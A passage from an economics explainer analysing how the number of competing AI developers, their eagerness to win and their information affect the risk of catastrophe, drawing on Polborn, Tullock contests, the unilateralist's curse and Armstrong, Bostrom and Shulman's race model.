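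The leap in recklessness benefits a racer more than its first small steps suggest, because each step adds most to the chance of winning when that chance is 50 percent. At α = 30, becoming 1 percent more reckless adds about 2.7 percentage points to a 10 percent chance of winning, but about 7.5 points to a 50 percent chance. A racer with nine rivals starts at 10 percent, so its steps add more as its chance rises toward 50 percent. With only one rival, a racer starts at 50 percent, so in the linear example no later step is worth taking if the first one isn't.

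Finding the lowest risk that can last requires checking every possible leap. The next table compares the results with Polborn's formula, assuming that removing all restrictions would carry a 50 percent risk, which is high enough to include the leaps that matter.

| Racers | α = 3, small pushes only | α = 3, leaps included | α = 30, small pushes only | α = 30, leaps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
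| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 24.9% |

The risk is still highest with two racers in both cases, but adding racers reduces it less than the formula implies. At α = 30, going from two racers to ten cuts the risk by about a sixth, not by half. Even with a hundred racers, the risk would be about 25 percent, compared with 3 percent under the formula. The formula is more accurate in less decisive races, and in the linear example it is exact when α is 1 or less.

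Considering only small changes in strategy has also led to a wrong prediction in an ordinary contest. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, discuss a laboratory contest in which two people bid for an $8 prize with α = 3. By that reasoning, each should bid $6. But if both do so, each loses $2 on average and would do better to bid nothing. The experimenters had taken $6 as the theoretical prediction, and rejected it when people bid an average of $3.34. In the true equilibrium, players choose their bids at random, and Baye and colleagues show that their combined bids average no more than the value of the prize.

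The shortcut fails at a lower α when there are more players. Schweinzer and Segev (2008), in *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests*, prove that when every unit of effort costs the same, N identical racers can settle on a common level of effort only if α is at most N/(N−1). This limit is 2 for two racers, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. Racers in those contests are tempted to abandon the common level by giving up, whereas racers in Polborn's are tempted to leap ahead.

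### When a third racer makes things worse

Whether an extra rival makes a leap more or less attractive depends on how far the racer would leap. Let A be the factor by which the leap multiplies the racer's strength in the contest, so that moving from x to y gives A = (y/x)^α. The racer's chance of winning becomes A/(N − 1 + A), and the leap pays if

(1 + πA/(N − 1 + A)) / (1 + π/N) > S(x)/S(y)

where S(x) and S(y) are the chances of survival at the old and new levels. Only the left side depends on the number of racers. Comparing it for N and N + 1 racers shows that the extra rival makes the leap less attractive if

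N(N − 1) > A(1 + π)

and more attractive if the inequality is reversed. This holds for any F, not just the linear one.

With two racers and π = 0.1, the dividing line is A = 1.82. A racer reaches it by becoming 22 percent more reckless if α = 3, but only 2 percent more reckless if α = 30. Adding a third racer makes any move with a larger A more tempting. The reason is the same as for the coin toss in a crowded tournament. A move that makes victory almost certain raises a racer's chance of winning by about 50 percentage points against one equal rival, and by about 90 against nine.

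In the linear example, long leaps carry enough extra danger that the best equilibrium still improves as racers join. If risk rises with x in a different way, the best equilibrium can get worse. Suppose α = 10, π = 0.1, and the risk climbs steeply from 0 to 5 percent just past the safe level, then barely rises until x is twice that level. A technology might follow this pattern if a single decision, such as letting an AI system act without human approval, accounted for most of the danger.

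Two racers would stay almost exactly at the safe level. A win again scores 10 points and a catastrophe −100. If one racer doubled its recklessness, it would be nearly certain to win, but its expected winnings would rise by only 4.5 points, from 5 to 9.5, while the danger would lower its expected score by 5. With three racers, expected winnings start at 3.3 points, so the same doubling adds 6.1, which outweighs the danger. Three racers therefore cannot stay near the safe level, and they run at least a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Doubling becomes more attractive with each added racer until there are 35, and it would stop being worthwhile only with more than 900.

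Polborn's claim that two is the worst number of racers therefore doesn't hold for every danger his assumptions allow. It is most credible where a racer can gain only a little at a time, either because a lead brings little advantage or because rivals would notice and respond before the racer got far ahead. In his model, racers can't respond to each other because they all choose at once.

### Larger prizes

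Even for small pushes, the worst number is two only if racers don't value winning too highly. A small push hardly changes a racer's strength, so A is close to 1, and the test above becomes

N² − N − 1 > π

If this holds, moving from N to N + 1 racers lowers the temptation. At N = 2 the left side is 1, so Polborn assumes that π is at most 1. A racer with π = 1 would be indifferent between losing the race safely and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everybody would refuse such a gamble, whatever the prize.

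Small pushes are most tempting with three racers when π is between 1 and 5, and with four racers when π is between 5 and 11. For π = 3 and α = 1, where leaps make no difference, the linear example gives a risk of 23.1 percent with two racers, 25.0 percent with three, 24.3 percent with four and 17.2 percent with ten. Risk is therefore highest with three racers, but only about two percentage points higher than with two.

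A racer with π = 3 would accept a three-in-four chance of catastrophe for a one-in-four chance of victory. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting those odds when the catastrophe is death. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of dying. At that rate, a racer's π would exceed 1 only if winning were worth more than $10 million to them. The rate applies only to small risks, though, since, as Polborn remarks, few people would agree to certain death for $10 million.

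A company may have less to lose than a person. If a start-up's worst outcome is bankruptcy and its best is dominance of a huge market, its π could be far above 1. Polborn lets "catastrophe" include lesser disasters, such as severe social disruption when AI replaces most traditional jobs. He also applies the model to criminal gangs, which all suffer if their violence provokes a government crackdown.

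In the extreme case, a racer loses only its chance at the prize if a catastrophe occurs. The temptation then approaches α(N−1)/N, which rises with every new racer, from half of α with two racers to nine-tenths with ten. The dilution effect remains, but a racer with many rivals expects to win so little that it has little to lose in a catastrophe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make an assumption of this kind in *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. A disaster would permanently reduce both firms' profits to zero but do them no other harm. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology never passes a certain ceiling in equilibrium. In one example, firms split a growing market according to how advanced they are, and the ceiling is a technology level of about 3.5 with the numbers used for one of the charts. The paper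 solves this example only for two firms, but splitting the market among ten by the same rule would raise the ceiling to about 4.5, so more firms would carry the technology further into danger.

Whether extra rivals reduce risk-taking therefore depends partly on whether decision-makers expect to die in the catastrophe or think only of their firm's future profits.

### One threshold or many

In Polborn's model, a single threshold determines how far any technology can go before disaster. If developers use different methods, each may have its own threshold. When all racers share a threshold, the best equilibrium in the linear example with π = 0.1 and α = 1 carries a 2.3 percent risk of disaster with two racers and 0.9 percent with ten.

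In this version of the model, each racer has its own independent threshold, and everything else stays the same. A small push has the same effect as before on the racer's chance of winning and on the chance that its own technology causes a catastrophe. Each racer therefore still runs a 2.3 percent risk when there are two racers and a 0.9 percent risk when there are ten. But any one of them can now cause the catastrophe, so the total risk rises from 4.6 percent with two racers to 8.5 percent with ten.

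Similar technologies don't make a race safer in every respect, however. With a shared threshold, a racer behind the leader can catch up without adding to the danger, which pulls everyone to the same level. With separate thresholds, catching up always adds some risk, so a cautious racer has a reason to stay behind. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) studies when firms deploy AI rather than how tightly they restrict it, and finds that firms are more likely to race to deploy too early when their technologies are more closely correlated.

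### The other equilibria

The results so far concern the best equilibrium, but the race also has a much worse one, in which every racer removes all restrictions. If all the others have done this, a racer that keeps some restrictions is less likely to win and no less likely to suffer the catastrophe, so it removes them too. This equilibrium exists for any number of racers, however little they value winning.

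There are usually many equilibria in between. In the linear example with α = 3 and a maximum risk of 50 percent, two racers can settle at any risk from 6.7 to 50 percent, and ten can settle at any risk from 3.4 to 50 percent. At each of these levels, no racer gains by taking more risk, because that would add to the danger, or by taking less alone, because the others would still be just as dangerous. Adding racers makes lower risks possible but doesn't rule out the higher ones.

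Polborn gives two reasons to focus on the best equilibrium. The first comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 studied public goods that are only as good as the smallest contribution, such as a sea wall that is only as strong as its weakest stretch. He argued that people in such situations will naturally coordinate on the best outcome because everybody prefers it. The second is that if the racers chose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, only the best equilibrium would remain. The first racer could then choose the safest equilibrium level, knowing that the rest would match it.

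The second reason depends on racers being able to see what the others have done. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when they can't see it immediately. Until its rival finds out, a firm that stops first earns less as the rival moves ahead, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If finding out takes long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

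If profits meet a further condition, detecting a stop quickly enough rules out endless racing. But each firm would still prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, so both may go past the ceiling. The average overshoot is roughly proportional to the average time it takes to detect a stop.

Distrust can have the same effect as slow news. In another version of the model, the danger is constant and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. At the intermediate level, detecting a stop sooner can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

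The heads of two AI companies described their own position in much the same way in January 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. But Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down.

The number of racers could affect which equilibrium they reach as well as how good the best one is. A single racer at the maximum is enough to pull up all the others, and in laboratory games with this structure, large groups often fail to coordinate on the best outcome. Even a small tendency to fail could outweigh dilution. In the linear example with α = 3, suppose two racers always reach their best equilibrium, with a risk of 6.7 percent. Suppose ten racers end up at the 50 percent maximum 7 percent of the time and otherwise reach their own best equilibrium,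 with a risk of 3.4 percent. The ten racers would then face a higher average risk than the two.

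## Unequal racers: why the most eager one sets the level

Real racers differ in how much they want to win, but in Polborn's model, a racer that cares even slightly about winning ends up exactly as reckless as the most eager one. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life, which Polborn treats as an eagerness of zero. Compton later relented, and the project went ahead after calculations put the risk at slightly under three in a million.

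### Catching up is free

Because a racer behind the leader can catch up without adding to the danger, all the racers share one level of recklessness, x, in equilibrium, however little some of them value the prize. To find out which levels can last, suppose one racer considers moving up from x to y. If everyone survives, its chance of winning rises from 1/N to some higher number q. The move doesn't pay if

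π·[S(y)·q − S(x)/N] ≤ F(y) − F(x)

where S is the chance of survival and F the chance of catastrophe. The right side is the extra danger, and the bracket is the change in the racer's chance of both surviving and winning. Both are the same for every racer, because they all start level, so only π differs. If the bracket is zero or negative, nobody gains by moving. If it is positive, the left side grows with π, so whenever a less eager racer would gain, the most eager one would gain too. If the most eager racer doesn't want to go higher, then nobody does.

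In the linear example with α = 3, two racers with π = 0.001 can settle at a 0.07 percent risk of catastrophe. If a racer with π = 0.1 joins them, the lowest risk at which they can settle rises to 6.1 percent, the same as if all three had π = 0.1. The two cautious racers are much worse off, but neither would be safer if it held back alone. Halving the newcomer's eagerness would cut the risk to 3.2 percent, but halving theirs would not change it.

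A cautious racer wouldn't help by leaving in protest, either. It would still suffer any catastrophe, and the risk of one would rise to 6.7 percent because the eager racer would have only one rival left. By staying in the race and keeping up, it reduces the eager racer's incentive to take risks.

### The weakest link

Safety in this model is a weakest-link good, like the sea wall, because the smallest contribution sets its level. Most public goods depend on the total contributed, as in a charity appeal. A best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine.

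Hirshleifer found in 1983 that people provide considerably more of a public good under the weakest-link rule than under the usual one. The sea wall example suggests why. An owner who skimps on one stretch floods along with everybody else, so nobody can leave the work to the neighbours. But if one owner wants a wall three metres high and all the others would prefer five, it will be three metres high, because the others gain nothing by building above the lowest stretch. So the least willing owner determines the wall's height, in the same way that the most eager racer determines how dangerous the race is.

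Someone who builds a low stretch of wall saves some money, but a racer that skimps on safety also takes part of the prize from the others. Polborn concludes that competition considerably weakens Hirshleifer's optimistic result.

The optimistic part has some experimental support. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected people to shirk least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But their participants chose in sequence, and in Polborn's model only the best equilibrium survives under that timing. The experiments are therefore less reassuring about racers who choose at the same time.

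Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study weakest-link goods when each person knows only their own cost of contributing. They find several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient. A race has a similar problem when nobody knows how eager the others are. A racer trying to match the leader has to guess how far the leader will go, and guessing too high raises the danger for everybody.

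### When keeping up costs money

In the version of Polborn's model where racers pay for each increase in x, those who value winning considerably less than the leader may stay behind. Polborn doesn't say how much less, but his payoffs imply a rule for small changes. At the lowest level that can last, the most eager racer's gain from a little more recklessness equals its loss, which is part money and part added danger. A racer below the top would spend the money but add no danger, so it keeps up only if its eagerness, as a fraction of the leader's, is at least as large as money's share of the leader's loss. If money makes up a quarter of that loss, a racer a quarter as eager as the leader keeps up, and one a tenth as eager falls behind.

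When pushing carries no danger and costs only money, that share is 100 percent, so only racers as eager as the leader match it. The race is then an ordinary contest between unequal racers, in which extra rivals have quite different effects.

### Unequal prizes in a raffle

Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved the raffle for any number of racers who value the prize differently. Suppose a racer values it at V and buys x of the X tickets sold, at $1 each. It stops buying when one more ticket adds exactly $1 to its expected prize:

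V(X − x)/X² = 1, so x = X(1 − X/V)

Adding up this equation over the m racers who buy tickets gives the total:

X = (m − 1)/Σ(1/V)

The symbol Σ means the sum of the 1/V terms for those m racers. If one racer values the prize at $300 and the other at $100, they spend $75 in total. The favourite, who values the prize more, spends $56 and wins three times in four, while the other spends $19. The next table shows what happens as more racers who value the prize at $100 join.

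| Rivals with a $100 prize | Favourite spends | Each rival spends | Total | Favourite's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $56 | $19 | $75 | 75% |
| 2 | $61 | $12 | $86 | 71% |
| 3 | $63 | $9 | $90 | 70% |
| 9 | $65 | $3 | $96 | 68% |

As the field grows, the favourite spends more and its rivals spend less. In this raffle, each racer spends the value it places on the prize times p(1−p), where p is its chance of winning, and p(1−p) is largest when p is 50 percent. An extra rival lowers the favourite's chance toward 50 percent, so its effort makes more difference, and pushes the other racers' chances further below 50 percent, so their effort makes less. If the favourite values the prize at least twice as much as its rivals do, its chance never falls below 50 percent, and it spends more with each such rival that joins.

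Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, proves that, in general, adding a racer to an unequal raffle increases total spending and reduces everybody else's chance of winning, but an individual racer may spend more or less. So the dilution effect can apply to most racers but not to the one that spends the most.

Changing one racer's eagerness also has different effects in the raffle and in Polborn's model. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) shows that in the raffle, both racers try harder when the underdog's prize grows. If the $100 racer's prize rises to $200, that racer spends $48 and the favourite spends $72. The same change would have no effect in Polborn's model, because the underdog is still the less eager of the two. When the favourite's prize grows instead, the favourite tries harder in both models, but the underdog eases off in the raffle and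 tries harder in Polborn's model.

A racer can also be ahead because of ability rather than eagerness. Suppose one of two racers has a head start in a contest where each score is effort plus luck. An extra point changes the result only in a close finish, and both racers have the same chance of a close finish, so both get the same return on effort. *Player strength and effort in contests* notes that two such racers always have an equilibrium in which they try equally hard, however unequal their strength. This is an exception to the standard result that stronger contestants try harder.

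### How many racers count

Adding a third racer to the raffle may change nothing. When the $300 and $100 racers have bought $75 worth of tickets between them, the first ticket a third racer buys has about a 1 in 75 chance of winning. If the third racer values the prize at less than $75, that ticket is worth less than the $1 it costs, so the third racer stays out and the other two have no reason to change how many tickets they buy.

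A keen newcomer can drive others out. If the third racer values the prize at $300, the two keen racers spend $75 each, and the $100 racer gives up because their combined $150 is more than the prize is worth to it. Two racers are still competing, but total spending has doubled. The number competing can even fall. In an example from *Rent-seeking contests with private valuations* (Gallice, 2014), three racers value the prize at 36, 25 and 16, and all compete. If a fourth racer who values it at 90 joins, only that racer and the one at 36 still compete.

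The number of entrants can therefore be a poor guide to how many racers matter. A common estimate of this effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the racers' squared chances of winning. It equals N when all N racers have the same chance, but it is only 2.1 for the ten racers in the last row of the table.

Polborn gives all his racers the same strength, so each of N racers has a 1/N chance of winning when they are equally reckless. Suppose instead that one of ten racers has better staff or equipment and would win half the time at equal recklessness, while the other nine share the remaining half. The strong racer then has the same incentive to take risks as a racer with a single equal rival. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the lowest risk that can last in the linear example is therefore 6.7 percent. For ten equally strong racers, Polborn's formula gives only 2.6 percent, or 3.4 percent after allowing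 for leaps. Adding weak developers would do little to restrain a dominant one unless they substantially reduced its chance of winning.

The number of racers still competing can also fall as a race goes on. *Multi-player race* (Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues, 2018) studies a race in which the prize goes to the first racer to win a set number of battles, each of which works like a raffle. Once any two racers have each won a battle, the others stop trying.

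Suppose the first racer to win two battles gets a $100 prize. When two racers have one win each, each spends $25 on the third battle, as in an ordinary two-person raffle. A racer with no wins could still enter, but a win would only bring it level with the other two, and a place in a three-way tie is worth about $11 after the cost of the final battle. A $1 ticket would have about a 2 percent chance of winning the third battle, so it would be worth only about 22 cents.

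The number of entrants still matters at the start. Under Zou and Cai's formulas for this race in *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, each racer spends $14 on the first battle when there are three racers and $5 when there are ten. But the dilution effect disappears if the race reaches a third battle, when it is closest to being decided. The two leaders then spend $25 each, whether the race began with three racers or ten.

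Zou and Cai tested this with 120 people at Virginia Tech, who competed in groups of three or six for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10. In the raffle version, people without a win should have spent nothing in the third battle. They spent an average of 164 tokens in groups of three and 118 in groups of six, while those with a win spent 278 and 295. People who had spent more in earlier battles overspent more when they were behind, which Zou and Cai attribute to the sunk cost fallacy. In real races, fewer trailing racers may therefore drop out than the theory implies, although in the experiment they dropped out more often in the larger groups.

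### The next racer may be the most eager yet

In the examples so far, the racers know how eager the others are. Gallice examines a raffle in which each racer knows only its own prize and the average prize. If the average is $100, a racer with an average prize behaves as in the ordinary raffle and spends less as rivals join. A racer with a $400 prize spends more as rivals join, from $75 against one rival to $99 against nine.

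Racers in Gallice's model treat every rival as average, but in a dangerous race the most eager racer matters more than the typical one. A larger field is more likely to include someone very eager. If racers join in random order, the third to join has a one in three chance of being the most eager so far, and the tenth has a one in ten chance. Polborn's result that extra racers reduce the danger assumes that the highest π stays fixed, so it omits this selection effect.

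Suppose each racer's eagerness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The most eager of N racers then has an expected π of N/(N + 1). If α = 1, putting this value into Polborn's formula for the temptation to make a small push gives

(N − 1)/(N(N + 2))

| Racers | Expected highest π | Temptation | Temptation if π stayed at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.133 | 0.121 |
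| 4 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.075 | 0.056 |

Three racers are now slightly worse than two, and four are as bad as two. In the linear example, the risk of catastrophe is 11.1 percent with two racers, 11.8 percent with three and 7.0 percent with ten. Averaging over every possible set of racers, instead of using the expected maximum, changes the temptation only slightly, and three is still the worst number. In a large field, dilution outweighs the rise in the maximum because no racer's π can exceed 1, which leaves each newcomer less room to raise it.

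If there is no such limit, adding racers can increase the risk, because the most eager member of a larger group tends to be more eager. Suppose eagerness has the heavy-tailed distribution F = π/(0.1 + π), so that half of all potential racers have π below 0.1 but a few are vastly more eager. The median value of the highest π is 0.24 with two racers, 0.38 with three and 1.39 with ten. The temptation rises from 0.054 to 0.076 and then to 0.110, and the risk in the linear example almost doubles, from 5.1 to 9.9 percent.

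Which case is more realistic depends on the catastrophe. If it would kill the racers, hardly any would have π above 1, which rules out the heavy tail. If the worst outcome is bankruptcy, π could be much higher and vary widely between firms.

Racers don't join at random, however. In the raffle, the least eager stay out, so the people who enter are keener than the population they come from. Some may also misjudge their prospects. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models racers who overestimate how much their own effort affects the result. More overconfidence always brings in more entrants. It makes them try harder when overconfidence is low relative to the number of racers, but ease off when it is high.

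An organiser who admits only the strongest applicants changes both the number of rivals and their quality. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies a contest in which the greatest effort always wins and each applicant knows only their own ability. If the organiser admits two of 100 applicants, each has only one rival, but knows that rival must be very good. As the organiser admits more people, an admitted applicant's effort can rise or fall, but it is highest when everybody gets in. This holds for any distribution of ability, so in this kind of contest, opening the field to everyone doesn't reduce the strongest participants' effort.

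### The unilateralist's curse

Racers may differ in their estimates of the danger as well as in their eagerness. In Polborn's model they all use the same estimate, F, but in 1942 the physicist Hans Bethe was sure that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, while others were less certain. Suppose that in the linear example, one of two racers with π = 0.1 and α = 1 believes each unit of recklessness is half as dangerous as it really is. That racer will be twice as reckless, and the other, though better informed, will gain by matching it. The true risk rises from 2.3 to 4.7 percent.

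Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar problem among people who aren't competing. Each of several people can take a step that would affect everybody, and each wants to take it only if it would do good overall. But they judge its value imperfectly, and any one of them can make it happen, so the decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, for example, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who reportedly thought a few "could do little harm".

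In their main example, the step does one unit of harm, and people's errors in judging it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 29 percent with two people, about 50 percent with four and 82 percent with ten. Adding people always makes the mistake more likely, because there is no prize to share and therefore no dilution to offset selection.

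Careful reasoning can reduce the problem. A person's decision to act matters only if all the others have held back, and their restraint is evidence that acting would be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high each person's estimate of the step's value should be before acting, assuming everyone shares the same prior beliefs about that value. Someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but each of two people should wait for at least 0.54 units, and each of four for about 1 unit. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* adds that simply acting on one's first impression isn't an equilibrium for rational agents.

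This remedy is weaker in a race. If all its rivals hold back, a racer has reason to think the technology is dangerous, but it also has a better chance of winning by pushing ahead. A racer that pushes ahead because it badly wants to win hasn't necessarily misjudged anything, so thinking harder about the evidence may not change its mind.

Critics doubt that the curse does much harm in practice. In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (2020), David Hornbein argues that acting without society's consent has usually turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. This objection is fair for ordinary innovations but weaker for catastrophes that would kill everyone, since nobody could have survived one to record it.

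Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often limit the damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

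## Models in which more racers mean more danger

Adding racers can increase the danger even when they are all equally eager and agree about the risks. Three models of AI development produce this result, each for a different reason. They differ from Polborn's model mainly in what a racer expects to lose by cutting corners. In his model, a racer's own recklessness can kill it whether or not it would have won, so the expected loss hardly depends on the number of rivals. If the expected loss instead shrinks as rivals join, each racer may become more careless even though it has less to gain.

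### Only the winner can do harm

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the three, describes N teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams then stop, so their precautions never matter.

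For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is therefore 80 percent, when it would have been 40 percent if the more capable team had won.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The disaster could be something other than extinction. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that a complete ban on the technology could also leave every firm with nothing.

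In the first case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Capability then works like uniform luck in the Lazear and Rosen model, so extra rivals don't change how much a team gains by cutting corners. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, whether it has one rival or nine.

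Winning is worth s to the team on average, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is se, so the team gains ε·se/µ from the cut. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/N. The expected cost is therefore ε/N. A team stops cutting when the two are equal:

se/µ = 1/N, so s = µ/(eN)

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(eN), or zero if µ is at least eN. With e = µ = 1, it is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. A team with nine rivals gains as much from a small cut in safety as a team with one, but it sees a 90 percent chance that another team will win and its own carelessness won't matter. Because all ten teams reason this way, the winner will also have cut safety.

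In this version, racers have no more incentive to make large cuts than small ones, so the formula needs no correction for the kind of large jumps that weaken Polborn's result.

Larger fields are more dangerous even when the teams feel little enmity toward each other. Polborn's eagerness, π, corresponds to e/(1 − e) here, so his upper limit of π = 1 is an enmity of 0.5, and an enmity of 1 means that π is infinite. At π = 0.1, or an enmity of about 0.09, the risk rises from 45 percent with two teams to 89 percent with ten if µ = 0.1. Low enmity does make it easier for a race to be completely safe. If µ = 1, teams with the same enmity take no risk until there are more than eleven of them.

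This risk depends on the number of teams and their enmity only through their product, eN, so halving enmity would offset doubling the number of teams. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by firms to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Such a pledge makes losing less bad compared with winning. If firms pledged half their winnings and valued the donations as highly as their own profits, effective enmity would halve.

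### What the teams know

Teams that know their own capability behave differently. If a team with capability x knows only that its rivals' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, it chooses

s = x/(1 + e(N − 1))

until this reaches 1. An able team is already likely to win, so it can afford precautions. But every extra rival raises the capability a team needs before it feels safe enough to take no risks. With e = 0.5, that threshold is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five.

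Adding rivals therefore pushes teams with higher capability into taking risks. But the most capable team always wins in this version, and the best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two. Which effect is larger depends on µ.

At µ = 3, the better of two teams falls below the threshold of 1.5 a quarter of the time, and the risk in those cases averages one in three, so the overall risk is 8.3 percent. With five teams, the threshold is 3, which nobody can exceed, so the winner always takes some risk. That risk averages one in six, or 16.7 percent, twice the overall risk with two teams.

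At µ = 5, the better of two teams falls below its threshold only 9 percent of the time, which brings the overall risk down to 3.0 percent. With five teams, the threshold is higher, and each team has a 60 percent chance of being below it. The winner is below it only if all five are, which happens 7.8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). In that case, the winner's average risk is one in six, so the overall risk is 1.3 percent. Five teams are safer than two when µ is above about 3.8.

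When every team's capability is public, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the second-place team. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team would have to drop to 0.2 to draw level. Winning at that level would be worth 0.2 to the second team, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

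Extra teams make this kind of race more dangerous because they shorten the lead. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(N + 1), which is a third of the full range with two teams and a sixth with five.

The next table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues with e = 0.5. Each cell gives the chance of disaster with two teams, then with five.

| µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
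|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 60% | 55.6% → 72.2% | 41.7% → 67.2% |
| 3 | 0% → 0% | 8.3% → 16.7% | 15.7% → 33.5% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 3.0% → 1.3% | 9.7% → 21.9% |

In every case compared, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams makes the race safer only when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and gains little by skimping on precautions.

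### Which assumption reverses the result

Polborn points out that all his racers end up with a product to compete with, whereas the race between Armstrong's teams ends at the first success. The two models also assume different kinds of luck, since Polborn uses the raffle's rule. Either difference might explain why the models disagree.

The calculations below, which are in neither paper, vary one at a time the kind of luck and whose precautions count, to help separate their effects. They keep the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues, with e = 0.5 and nobody's capability known. In each case, the spread of luck is set so that two teams run a 50 percent risk. The table gives the risk with ten teams, using the best equilibrium where there are several and allowing for leaps.

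| Kind of luck | Only the winner's precautions count | The least careful team's precautions count |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% | 63% |
| Gumbel (the raffle) | 72% | 31% |
| Exponential | 50% | 0% |

In the first column, ten teams are never safer than two, whichever kind of luck is assumed. Under Gumbel luck, going from two teams to ten reduces the return on a small push by 64 percent. It reduces a team's chance of winning, and with it the chance that the team's own carelessness will matter, by 80 percent. Because the return falls by less, each team has more incentive to take risks. Under exponential luck both fall by 80 percent, so the number of teams makes no difference.

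The second column uses Polborn's rule, in which any team's carelessness can cause the disaster. A team's own recklessness can then hurt it even if a rival would have won. With raffle-like luck, this change alone turns a rise from 50 to 72 percent into a fall from 50 to 31 percent. But under uniform luck, adding teams doesn't dilute the benefit at all and still increases the danger.

The most important question is whether the first success ends the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be so powerful that nothing its rivals do afterwards matters. If the rivals instead keep developing their own systems, a losing team can still cause a disaster, so each team has to count the full risk of its own carelessness, even if it is unlikely to come first.

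### Spreading the hazard across labs

In Gan's model, the other labs' systems do matter. Each lab goes through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A higher share gets it through the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research. Safety research reduces the hazard at every later stage, and with Gan's numbers, a year of it at the usual rate cuts that hazard by almost two-thirds.

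Gan defines the value of a month as the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. In the main calibration, this value is higher when labs are moving faster, so labs slow down until it falls to what Gan calls a hurdle, the lowest value at which they would still accept a delay. Without a prize for speed, the hurdle is Nr, where r is the monthly discount rate. This formula gives the figures in the first section.

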